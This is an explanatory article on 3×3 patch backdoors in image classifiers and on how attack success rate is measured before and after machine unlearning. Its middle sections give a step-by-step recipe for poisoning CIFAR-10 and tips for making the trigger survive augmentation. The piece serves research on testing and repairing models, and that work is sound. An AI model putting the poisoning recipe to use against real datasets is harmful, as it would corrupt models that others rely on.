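# Backdoors from 3×3 patch triggers and attack success rate before and after unlearning

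## What a patch backdoor is and what unlearning is asked to do

A patch backdoor is a fault that an attacker trains into an image classifier. The classifier works normally on ordinary images, but when a small fixed pattern appears, such as a white square of 3×3 pixels in one corner, it outputs a class the attacker chose, whatever else the image shows. The attacker usually plants the backdoor through the training data. Machine unlearning is therefore an obvious candidate for removing it, because unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Researchers judge the result by comparing how often the pattern works before and after unlearning.

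### How a few images teach a classifier a false rule

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each class it can name. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and ships. Its images are 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Training sets the classifier's parameters, often millions of them, which determine how it maps an input to an output. The training set pairs each image x with a label y, which names the class the image supposedly shows. If F(x) is the classifier's output, the loss L(F(x), y) is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the sum of the losses over the whole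 set is small, regardless of whether the labels are correct.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model's overall performance, and others aim to change its answer on a few particular images. A backdoor attack targets every image that carries a certain pattern, the trigger, and the standard version aims to make the model assign them all to one class, the target class.

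Suppose the trigger is the white 3×3 square and the target class is aeroplane. The attacker creates a poisoned sample by taking a photograph of a ship, turning nine pixels in the bottom right corner white and changing the label to aeroplane. If the attacker does this to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the poison rate is 1%. The patch covers only nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, but the 500 images show cats, ships and trucks and have little in common except the patch and the false label. Parameters that link the patch to the label therefore lower the loss on all 500 images, and they barely raise it on the rest of the training set, where the patch does not occur.

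*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack, illustrates the outcome with two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's class whenever the detector fires. The attacker cannot add a second network because the user fixes the architecture, but training on poisoned data produces weights that do both jobs in one network. In a clean-label variant, the attacker cannot change the labels and stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Vassilev and colleagues note that this variant typically takes more poisoned samples.

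A backdoor is put into a model by an attacker during training, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model trained on good data gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models. To create one for a street-sign classifier, an attacker has to compute which stickers on a stop sign will cause an error, and can only use the patterns that the computation finds. A backdoor attacker can choose a pattern, such as a yellow Post-it note, and train the model to react to it. However, this attacker has to alter both the training data and the image at the time of use. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both.

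A backdoor and a natural bias have different origins, but they can be hard to tell apart in a trained model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives an example using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The backdoored copy had "banana" as its target class and a wave pattern across the image as its trigger. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the trigger from this copy, the pattern they obtained produced "television" instead. It also produced "television" on every image in the original CLIP, so they had found a bias of the original model. They identified the true target only by comparing the output scores of the two models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation from Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

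### Who can plant one

Gu and colleagues considered attacks on outsourced training. Training a large network can take weeks of computation, so a user hands the job to a contractor and receives the trained parameters. A dishonest contractor is about as strong as an attacker can be, because they can add samples and labels, change the learning rate or write individual weights by hand, as long as the user accepts the final model.

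A publisher of pretrained models can also plant a backdoor. People download these models and adapt them to their own tasks with a little further training, which the backdoor can survive. After Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs on Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

Someone who can only put images on the web has far less control, and for years researchers studying poisoning simply assumed that such a person could get them into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a cheap way to do it. Datasets such as LAION-400M, with some 400 million captioned images, are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image from the old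 address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. Across the ten datasets they examined, $1,000 would have bought control over at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. They add that existing attacks on uncurated data often need to control just 0.01% of it.

This attacker cannot edit the captions or labels, which stay fixed in the list, but is not limited to the clean-label variant. The attacker can choose domains by the captions of their images, then serve new images that don't match those captions. For example, serving a stamped photograph of a ship from an address whose image is captioned as an aeroplane produces the same poisoned sample as before.

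Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them, and none was an image classifier. Most of the evidence on patch backdoors comes from researchers who attack their own models.

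### Why a test on clean images misses it

Whoever the attacker is, the backdoored model has to meet two conditions. Gu and colleagues express the first as a threshold. The user keeps back a validation set, a batch of correctly labelled images that played no part in training, and rejects the model if its accuracy there is below some value a. The other condition is that the trigger works. With T(x) for the image x after the attacker has stamped the trigger on it, and t for the target class, the attacker wants

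accuracy on clean images ≥ a, and F(T(x)) = t for nearly every x.

Two measurements correspond to these aims. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, excluding images that truly belong to that class.

A validation set contains no stamped images, so a model can score well on it whatever its ASR. In the CLIP experiment, the original model had a clean accuracy of 63.34%, while the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 61.36% and an ASR of 99.01%. Someone with the original model could see the two-point drop, but a user who ordered a model from a contractor can only check its accuracy against the threshold. The user also can't test for the trigger directly, because only the attacker knows what to stamp.

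Cruder poisoning is easy to detect. Gu and colleagues mention an attack by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training. By poisoning 10% of the data, an attacker could make the model misclassify a whole class with a 99% success rate. Any validation set containing that class would reveal the damage.

### From deletion requests to repair

Machine unlearning began with a concern about privacy rather than backdoors. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang asked how a system could completely forget a person's data. The European Union's highest court had recently upheld a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under that ruling. Deleting a record from a database is not enough if a model has learned from it, because traces of the record remain in the model's parameters. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 survey of the field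 by Li, Zhou and colleagues, describes how privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA have since given legal force to requests to delete personal data.

The samples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. If A is the training algorithm and D the full training set, the existing model is A(D), and the goal is A(retain set), the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Exact unlearning discards the existing model and retrains from scratch on the retain set, which can be slow. Cao and Yang describe a detector for malicious JavaScript that took more than a day to retrain to forget a polluted sample. Their faster method took less than a second, but it works only for models whose training reduces to a small number of sums, and Li and colleagues point out that it does not extend to deep learning. For deep networks, a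 scheme called SISA reduces the amount of retraining needed by splitting the training set into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion affects only the sub-models whose shards held the deleted samples.

Approximate unlearning changes the trained model's parameters directly so that the model behaves roughly as A(retain set) would. This is much quicker but gives weaker guarantees, because some information about the forget set may remain in the parameters.

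Cao and Yang already gave security, as well as privacy, as a reason for unlearning. Once an operator has identified the samples an attacker used to pollute a detector, the detector has to forget them to become safe again. Removing private data and removing poison are both called unlearning, but they differ in ways that *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) explains.

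Removing a correctly labelled holiday photograph at its owner's request tends to make the model slightly worse, a loss the provider accepts for the sake of privacy. Removing the influence of the stamped ship ought to make the model better, at least on images with the trigger, because the ship's label is false. Some privacy methods push the model's output on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all classes. That may be tolerable for the photograph, but it is useless as a repair because the model has to classify a ship with a patch on it as a ship. Goel and colleagues therefore score a repair by its corrected accuracy, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class, together with its accuracy on everything else.

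The model may retain traces of the poisoned samples as long as the patch no longer changes its answer. The developer could even leave the ship in the training set under its correct label. A privacy method has to withstand an outsider who probes the model for signs that a given photograph was in the training set, but the poisoned samples don't need that protection.

The most consequential difference is in the forget set. A person who requests deletion specifies which records to remove. A developer who discovers poisoning has to find the samples, through monitoring, a detection method or a tip-off, and in a large dataset will probably find only some. Goel and colleagues write α for the fraction of all poisoned samples that is in the forget set. If α is 1, retraining from scratch gives the best outcome. If it is lower, the retain set still contains stamped ships labelled as aeroplanes, and retraining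 can teach the model the false rule again. Exact unlearning would then meet every requirement of privacy law but fail as a repair, and approximate methods that imitate retraining have the same problem. For Goel and colleagues, privacy unlearning is mainly a computational problem of obtaining the retrained model with less computation. Repair adds a statistical problem, because the developer must use the identified samples to undo the effect of those that remain undetected.

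### The before-and-after test

An experimenter can test this by implanting a backdoor in a model, training it on a dataset in which some images are stamped and relabelled. They measure the model's clean accuracy and ASR, run an unlearning method on the forget set, and then measure both again. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reports these four numbers for CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 5% and class 0 as the target. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports the same four for an attack in which the backdoor stays inactive until unlearning activates it. Clean accuracy is needed because a method could reduce the ASR to zero by ruining the model.

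One reason to test unlearning on a planted backdoor is to prepare for repairing a model with a real one. A developer facing a real backdoor did not implant it and may not know the trigger, so they cannot always measure the attack success rate on that model. The test gives them some idea of which methods work and how many of the poisoned samples they need to identify first.

Other researchers use the backdoor to test whether an unlearning method works. Li and colleagues describe a scheme by Sommer and colleagues in which people who contribute data stamp a trigger on their own images before handing them over. They later ask the provider to delete the images, then query the model with stamped ones. If the ASR stays high, this indicates that the provider has not removed the images' influence. However, the planted samples can hurt the model's performance, and a provider can easily spot a trigger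 made of a few altered pixels. For this test, it is enough for the ASR to fall to the level of a model that never saw the poisoned samples, but unlearning meant to repair a model must also restore the correct answers.

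## Implanting the backdoor with a 3×3 patch

Whether the aim is to repair a model or to check that a provider has deleted data, the test starts from a model with a working backdoor and a record of the images that put it there. On CIFAR-10, with a white patch, a poison rate of 1% and aeroplane as the target class, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Pick 500 of the 50,000 training images at random from the nine other classes and save their index numbers.
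2. In each of them, set the nine pixels where the last three rows meet the last three columns to white, which is 255 in all three colour channels.
3. Change each of the 500 labels to aeroplane.
4. Train a classifier on all 50,000 images with ordinary settings.
5. Train a second classifier with the same settings on the untouched dataset, for comparison.

The saved index numbers later define the forget set. Stamping must happen before the training code crops, flips or rescales the images, because an attacker who only supplies data doesn't control those steps. If m is a mask that equals 1 on the nine pixels and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the patch's colours, then the stamped image is T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p, computed pixel by pixel. A semi-transparent patch uses αm in place of m, where the opacity α lies between 0 and 1.

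The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings for some 8,000 pairings of attacks with defences. The CIFAR-10 models were trained for 100 passes over the data in batches of 128, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. None of these settings is specific to backdoors. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the step size or the batch size to make the training error converge. Unlike their dishonest contractor, an attacker who only poisons the data cannot change these settings, so a test of data poisoning should leave them unchanged.

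### The original experiments

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and reached 99.5% accuracy on clean data. They tested two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every unaltered image, so neither trigger could occur by accident.

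The single-target attack in BadNets relabelled stamped copies of one digit, say 1, as another, say 5. Across all 90 combinations with the single-pixel trigger, at most 0.09% of the stamped test images did not get the false label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. This attack is narrower than the procedure above, now called all-to-one, which sends stamped images of every class to one target. In the all-to-all attack, each digit has its own false label, so a stamped 3 is labelled 4 and a stamped 4 is labelled 5. The network then has to recognise the digit as well as detect the trigger, yet only 0.56% of stamped images did not get their false label, and the clean error was slightly lower than the original network's.

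For US traffic signs, the triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy was 90.0% without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% with the respective backdoors. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 76.3%, so the target class is worth checking separately. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

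### Why the model learns so small a mark

The 3×3 patch covers only 0.88% of a 32×32 image, but it predicts the label "aeroplane" almost perfectly. Wings and sky vary from image to image and sometimes appear with birds, but the patch has the same nine pixel values every time. It is also easy to detect, and training finds a feature sooner if the network can compute it easily. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, each a grid of weights that responds to one local pattern. The first-layer filters in the MNIST network are 5×5 pixels, so a single filter can cover the whole patch.

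Gu and colleagues visualised the first-layer filters of their all-to-all networks and found some that appeared only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, which they attribute partly to the stickers' varying sizes and angles. Those networks detected the stickers with three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, which were active only when a sticker was present. To test these neurons' influence, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining the network on Swedish signs. This lowered accuracy on stickered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons were not quite as separate from the rest of the network as their activations suggested.

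In *ReVeil*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) applied GradCAM to a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. GradCAM highlights the regions of an image that most influence a prediction, and here the highlighted area was concentrated around the patch.

The stamped images also affect training out of proportion to their number. Each training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The changes that reduce the loss on clean images differ across the ten classes and partly cancel out, but the same change reduces it for all the stamped images. Wu and colleagues measured the gradients for five attacks, including the white patch, at a poison rate of 10%. Early in training, the gradients of poisoned samples were much more similar to one another than those of clean samples were, and the average poisoned gradient was also much larger. The loss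 on stamped test images fell quickly and settled at a low value.

### How 3×3 became the usual size

Gu and colleagues give "a small 'x' in the corner" as an example of a trigger. An x drawn on a 3×3 grid fills the four corners and the centre, forming a checkerboard, which may be the source of later descriptions of their trigger. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, credit Gu and colleagues with a black-and-white 3×3 pattern in a corner and use it on CIFAR-10. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, also credit them with a black-and-white checkerboard. BackdoorBench uses a plain white 3×3 square flush in the bottom right corner, and Alam and colleagues put a checkerboard in the top left corner at an intensity of 0.7. Patch size also varies, and MUBox, a benchmark of unlearning methods, uses a 4×4 patch.

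Most of these researchers call their attack BadNets, so two results "against BadNets" may involve different triggers. Anyone who publishes a test should state the trigger's pattern, position and opacity.

The patch's pattern can affect the attack success rate. Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, implanted backdoors on CIFAR-10 using six different patches. At a poison rate of 5% and full opacity, a white patch had an attack success rate of 94.53% and a picture of an apple had 99.23%. A patch labeled "Mean" reached only 88.49%, even at a poison rate of 10%. Clean accuracy was about 70%, which is low for CIFAR-10, so these differences may not hold for more accurate networks.

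The checkerboard is also preferable in principle because many photographs have a white background or a bright sky, so their corners are already white. In training, such images pair something close to a white trigger with a true label, and in testing they can set off the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues could rule this out on MNIST. On photographs, a checkerboard of single pixels comes closer to ruling it out than a white patch does.

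### What cropping does to a patch in the corner

Most training code augments the data by using a randomly altered version of each image on every pass. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each side of the image with 4 pixels, crops a random 32×32 window from the resulting 40×40 image, and flips it left to right half the time.

The window can start at nine vertical and nine horizontal positions, which gives 81 possible crops. A patch flush in the bottom right corner lies in rows 34 to 36 of the enlarged image. If the window skips the first s rows, it covers rows s + 1 to s + 32, where s runs from 0 to 8. It contains all three patch rows for five of the nine values of s (4 to 8) and at least one for seven (2 to 8). The same holds for the columns. The whole patch is therefore in 5 × 5 = 25 of the 81 crops (31%), and at least part of it is in 7 × 7 = 49 (60%). The other 32 crops show a ship with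 no patch, labelled as an aeroplane. Only one crop in 81 leaves the patch flush in the corner, where it will be in the test images.

This helps reconcile measurements that seem to conflict. Li, Koren and colleagues trained without augmentation because they held that it hinders backdoors. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the loss on the patched training images was close to zero after two passes. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the enlarged edition of the benchmark, the training loss fell more slowly on patched images than on clean ones, although the final attack success rate was high. Wu, Chen and colleagues suspect that such a small patch does not withstand augmentation. The arithmetic supports this, because on the 40% of crops without a patch the network can lower the loss only by memorising individual images. The rapid fall in the 2022 supplement was measured on test images,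 which the training code does not crop.

Wu and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 models with the patch in a different place than in training. A patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. Left-to-right flips may explain this, since they put the patch in both top corners during training. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

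An experimenter who wants a dependable backdoor has several options:

- Turn augmentation off. The price is a weaker classifier: Tsipras and colleagues report a test accuracy of 92% with augmentation and 87% without.
- Move the patch four pixels in from both edges. All 81 crops then contain it whole.
- Stamp all four corners. Every crop then keeps at least one copy whole, though the trigger is no longer nine pixels but 36.

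The experimenter can also keep the augmentation and leave the patch flush with the corner, as long as they check that the backdoor works before trying to remove it.

### Patch size and image size

A 3×3 patch covers only 0.018% of a 224×224 image, a common input size for larger networks. It covers more if it is stamped before the image is enlarged. Wu and colleagues did this when they attacked a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of tiles. They stamped the patch on a 32×32 image and then enlarged the image to 224×224, which turned the patch into a 21×21 square that still covers 0.88% of the area. The attack success rate on the transformer was very high, but it was measured with this larger square rather than a nine-pixel patch.

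They also varied the size of the square on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Larger squares made the attack stronger but easier for defences to detect. Across datasets, the patch gave the least consistent results of the eight attacks they compared. It worked less well on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, but improved again on Tiny ImageNet, where they used a larger patch.

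Enlarging the patch is not always necessary, however. Alam and colleagues report a success rate of 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet with a 3×3 checkerboard, which covers 0.22% of the image at the dataset's original size of 64×64. They had adjusted the attack to obtain high rates, and they used a different pattern and network from Wu and colleagues, so the two results do not isolate the effect of size. The results suggest that a 3×3 patch can work on small images, but is too small to rely on without checking.

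### How many poisoned samples it takes

Implanting a backdoor takes fewer poisoned images than the early experiments implied. Gu and colleagues stressed that their MNIST attack succeeded even when only 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Their attacker controlled the training, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, so Gu and colleagues had little reason to look for the minimum. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, 75 poisoned images were enough, or 0.15% of the training set. Li, Koren and colleagues compared six attacks on the same dataset, and four of the attacks came close to 100% success with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

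The following results all come from models before any unlearning or other defence.

| Source | Trigger | Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | 3×3 checkerboard | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100.0% | 83.05% |
| Alam and colleagues | 3×3 checkerboard | GTSRB | 1% | 99.99% | 94.01% |
| Alam and colleagues | 3×3 checkerboard | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 99.01% | 67.85% |
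| Hsieh and colleagues | white patch | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 94.53% | 70.5% |
| Li, Koren and colleagues | BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 85.43% |
| Li, Koren and colleagues | BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 100% | 75.31% |

The rows differ in network and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the poison rate. Wu and colleagues varied only the rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and found that without a defence the attack success rate rose with it in most cases. The learned association between the trigger and the target label is less stable at low rates. In the 2022 supplement, they counted "forgetting events", in which a model assigns a training image its given label after one pass through the data but not after the next. Poisoned samples often had more of these events than clean ones at rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and often had fewer at 5% and 10%.

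Attack success also depends more on chance at low poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues note that repeating an attack with a new random choice of images can change its success rate widely. They also tried choosing the images on which a clean model was least certain, using three definitions of certainty. At 1%, none of the three clearly beat random choice, and at 10%, most strategies performed about equally well. A single model backdoored at a low rate is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to train several with different random seeds. Alam and colleagues, for example, averaged five runs.

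High poisoning rates lower clean accuracy. The network of Li, Koren and colleagues reached 89.12% on clean data, nearly four points more than with 10% poison. At 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 images falsely labelled as aeroplanes, as many as the real aeroplanes in the original set. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same imbalance arises at a much lower rate. Wu and colleagues stopped at 0.1% there so that the poisoned samples would not greatly outnumber the clean images of the target class, and the attack still worked well. High rates can also make a defence look better than it is, because poisoned samples stand out more from clean ones. Several of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested removed a backdoor more easily at 10% than at 5%. For a test of unlearning, a rate of about 1%, with a second, lower rate for comparison, seems reasonable.

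### Replacing images or adding copies, and choosing the labels

The procedure above overwrites 500 training images. Gu and colleagues instead kept the originals and added stamped copies. Each copy differs from its original only in the trigger and the label, so only the trigger can account for the different label. Copies also simplify the comparison after unlearning, because removing them restores the original dataset exactly, while removing overwritten images leaves the retain set 500 images short.

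The two methods give different poison rates. Adding poisoned copies of a share p of the images makes the poisoned share of the enlarged set p/(1 + p). For p = 1% this is 0.99%, a negligible difference, but for p = 50% it is 33%. Alam and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean ones.

Selecting images at random from the whole dataset causes a similar discrepancy. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the selected images already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct and they contribute less to the backdoor. Excluding that class, as in step 1, avoids this.

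BackdoorBench assigns all stamped images to a single target, class 0, which is the simplest choice for a first test. An all-to-all backdoor, which shifts the label of every class, is a harder test for some defences. Li, Koren and colleagues describe the tie to one target class as an inherent weakness of backdoor attacks and built their defence partly on it, but an all-to-all backdoor does not have that weakness. Because it has no single target class, the experimenter has to count a success whenever the model outputs the shifted label.

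### Keeping the labels correct

False labels can expose a real attack, because anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and computed its loss on a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisoned samples. Among the 300 or so images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them obviously mislabelled.

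Tsipras and colleagues found that a clean-label attack hardly works if it only stamps the patch on images of the target class. Even when they stamped 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already classify a stamped aeroplane by its wings, so training does little to make it rely on the patch.

They solved this by making the rest of the image less useful. One version used a generative network to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, added an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that raises the loss of a separately trained classifier. They limited the total change to 300 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 per number. To a human, the images still matched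 their labels. With 75 of these samples, the success rate passed 50% for half of the classes.

To confirm the mechanism, Tsipras and colleagues tracked the loss on the poisoned training images with and without the patch. With the patch, the loss was at least as low as on clean images, but without it the loss stayed high throughout training, which means the network had come to depend on the patch for these images. When they stamped the patch on all 5,000 images of the target class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified that class's ordinary test images.

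Augmentation weakens this attack far more than the standard one. With flips and small crops, a patch in one corner became essentially ineffective. Cropping the patch out of a poisoned aeroplane leaves a correctly labelled aeroplane, whereas cropping it out of a ship in the standard attack leaves a false label that the rest of the image cannot explain. Placing the pattern in all four corners solved the problem, and augmentation then raised the success rate. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that augmentation makes the images harder to classify, so the network relies more on the trigger.

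They could also make the corner patterns much fainter, adding or subtracting only 16 from each pixel value instead of painting it black or white. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images. The attacker can train with the faint pattern and use the full-strength one later. When the faint pattern succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the strong one succeeded on essentially all of them. An experimenter who tests a model only with the trigger used in training can therefore underestimate the backdoor.

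More recent clean-label attacks need fewer samples but do not use the nine-pixel patch. In *Checkerboard* (2026), the trigger is a fixed pattern that changes pixel values by at most 10 out of 255, and the attacker can compute it from a formula without training a model or seeing the data. On CIFAR-10, adding this pattern to 20 correctly labelled images, or 0.04% of the training set, produced an attack success rate of up to 95.72%.

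## Measuring attack success rate

An attack success rate such as 95.72% depends on which test images the experimenter stamps with the trigger and what they count as a success, and researchers don't all make the same choices. For a working backdoor, these choices hardly matter because most definitions give a rate close to 100%. After unlearning, the same model can score 3% under one definition and 12% under another, so a reader may draw opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor is gone.

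### The formulas

As before, T(x) is the stamped image and t the target class. Let f(x) be the class that the model outputs for image x, and y the image's true class. The non-target images are the test images with y ≠ t. The experimenter stamps all of them, runs the model and counts:

ASR = (non-target images with f(T(x)) = t) / (all non-target images)

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry write attack success rate as a conditional probability, Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t]. Riaz and Yu (2026) use the same formula in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class. If that class is aeroplane, a model that labels a stamped aeroplane as an aeroplane is correct whether or not it has a backdoor.

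Two other rates belong beside it:

Clean accuracy = (test images with f(x) = y) / (all test images)

Corrected accuracy = (non-target images with f(T(x)) = y) / (all non-target images)

A model can classify a stamped ship as the target class, "aeroplane", as its true class, or as a third class such as truck. ASR is the percentage of stamped images classified as the target class, corrected accuracy is the percentage classified as their true class, and the remainder are classified as something else. An unlearning method that only stops the model from classifying stamped ships as aeroplanes can therefore reduce the ASR to zero even if the model still misclassifies every ship. Clean accuracy reveals a ruined model, but narrower failures are harder to detect. For example, a model that never predicts "aeroplane" also has an ASR of 0%, and its clean accuracy falls by at most ten points because only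 a tenth of the test images are aeroplanes.

With just two classes there is no third outcome, and corrected accuracy is simply 100% minus the ASR.

Wu and colleagues call corrected accuracy "robust accuracy" and note that it and the ASR add up to at most 1. This is only guaranteed if images of the target class are excluded. If they are included on CIFAR-10, with aeroplane as the target class, every correctly classified stamped aeroplane counts towards both rates, and a perfect classifier would have an ASR of 10% and a corrected accuracy of 100%. Goel and colleagues' formula for corrected accuracy includes all images with the trigger, so a model that classifies every stamped image as an aeroplane would have a corrected accuracy of 10% before unlearning, instead of zero.

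Corrected accuracy should also be compared with a clean model's accuracy on the same stamped images, not with 100%. When Wu and colleagues tested defences on four datasets, the share of stamped images classified as neither the true class nor the attacker's target was smallest on CIFAR-10, then rose through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to the number of classes, since more candidates make it harder to recover the true one. But part of the gap comes from differences in clean accuracy. One of their networks reaches a clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so even a flawless repair would leave some 40% of the Tiny ImageNet images in wrong classes. Clean accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network is more accurate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

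### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. If the target class is aeroplane, the experimenter excludes the aeroplane images and stamps the patch on each of the other 9,000.

| Model | Stamped images sent to aeroplane (ASR) | Sent to the true class (corrected accuracy) | Sent to a third class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
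| Backdoored | 8,820 (98.0%) | 165 (1.8%) | 15 (0.2%) | 93.0% |
| Unlearned, method A | 270 (3.0%) | 8,100 (90.0%) | 630 (7.0%) | 92.0% |
| Unlearned, method B | 270 (3.0%) | 3,150 (35.0%) | 5,580 (62.0%) | 92.0% |
| Clean | 90 (1.0%) | 8,370 (93.0%) | 540 (6.0%) | 93.4% |

The clean model, trained without any poisoned samples, still takes 90 stamped images for aeroplanes. That 1.0% is the baseline rate:

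Baseline rate = (non-target images with f₀(T(x)) = t) / (all non-target images), where f₀ is the clean model.

No unlearning method needs to go below it, so the backdoor accounts for 98.0 − 1.0 = 97 points, and those are the points that unlearning can remove. Method A lowered the rate from 98.0% to 3.0%, which is 95 of the 97, or 98% of the removable effect. In general:

share removed = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before − baseline rate)

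It is equally true that the unlearned model labels three times as many stamped images "aeroplane" as the clean model does, an excess of 180. The percentage removed makes a small remainder look negligible and the ratio makes it look alarming, so it is best to publish the three rates themselves.

Methods A and B have the same ASR and clean accuracy, but B misclassifies nearly two thirds of the stamped images. BackdoorBench reports a commonly used summary score, the "defense effectiveness rate", which adds 1 to the drop in ASR, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy and halves the result. A method that changes nothing scores 0.5, while A and B both score (0.95 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.97. Wu and colleagues added a "robust improvement rate", which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in corrected accuracy. On that score, A gets 0.94 and B gets 0.66.

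### The error of leaving the target class in

Suppose the experimenter stamps all 10,000 test images, including the 1,000 aeroplanes, and counts every "aeroplane" prediction as a success. If the model from method A classifies 950 of the stamped aeroplanes correctly, the count is 270 + 950 = 1,220, and the measured attack success rate after unlearning rises from 3.0% to 12.2%. The mistake is easy to miss before unlearning because it raises the backdoored model's rate only from 98.0% to 98.2%, even if that model classifies all the aeroplanes correctly.

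If q is the target class's share of the test set and r is the model's accuracy on stamped images of that class, then

rate with the target class left in = (1 − q) × ASR + q × r

For a balanced set of ten classes, q is 0.1, so a perfect classifier has an ASR of 10%. A less accurate classifier has the same ASR if its mistakes are spread evenly across the classes. With K balanced classes and accuracy a, correct answers contribute a/K and mistakes contribute (1 − a)/K, which add up to 1/K for any a. This is why people treat 10% as chance on CIFAR-10, which is roughly right for rates calculated this way. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) leaves the target class in, so its retrained model has an ASR of around 10%.

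Once the target class is excluded, a harmless trained classifier scores well below the 10% that random guessing would give. A classifier with 82% accuracy gets 18% of the images wrong, and if it spreads these mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class receives 2% of the images. At 93% accuracy, each receives 0.8%. An ASR of 10% under the proper definition is thus about five times what the 82% classifier would produce by ordinary error, but a reader used to the definition that includes the target class could mistake it for complete removal.

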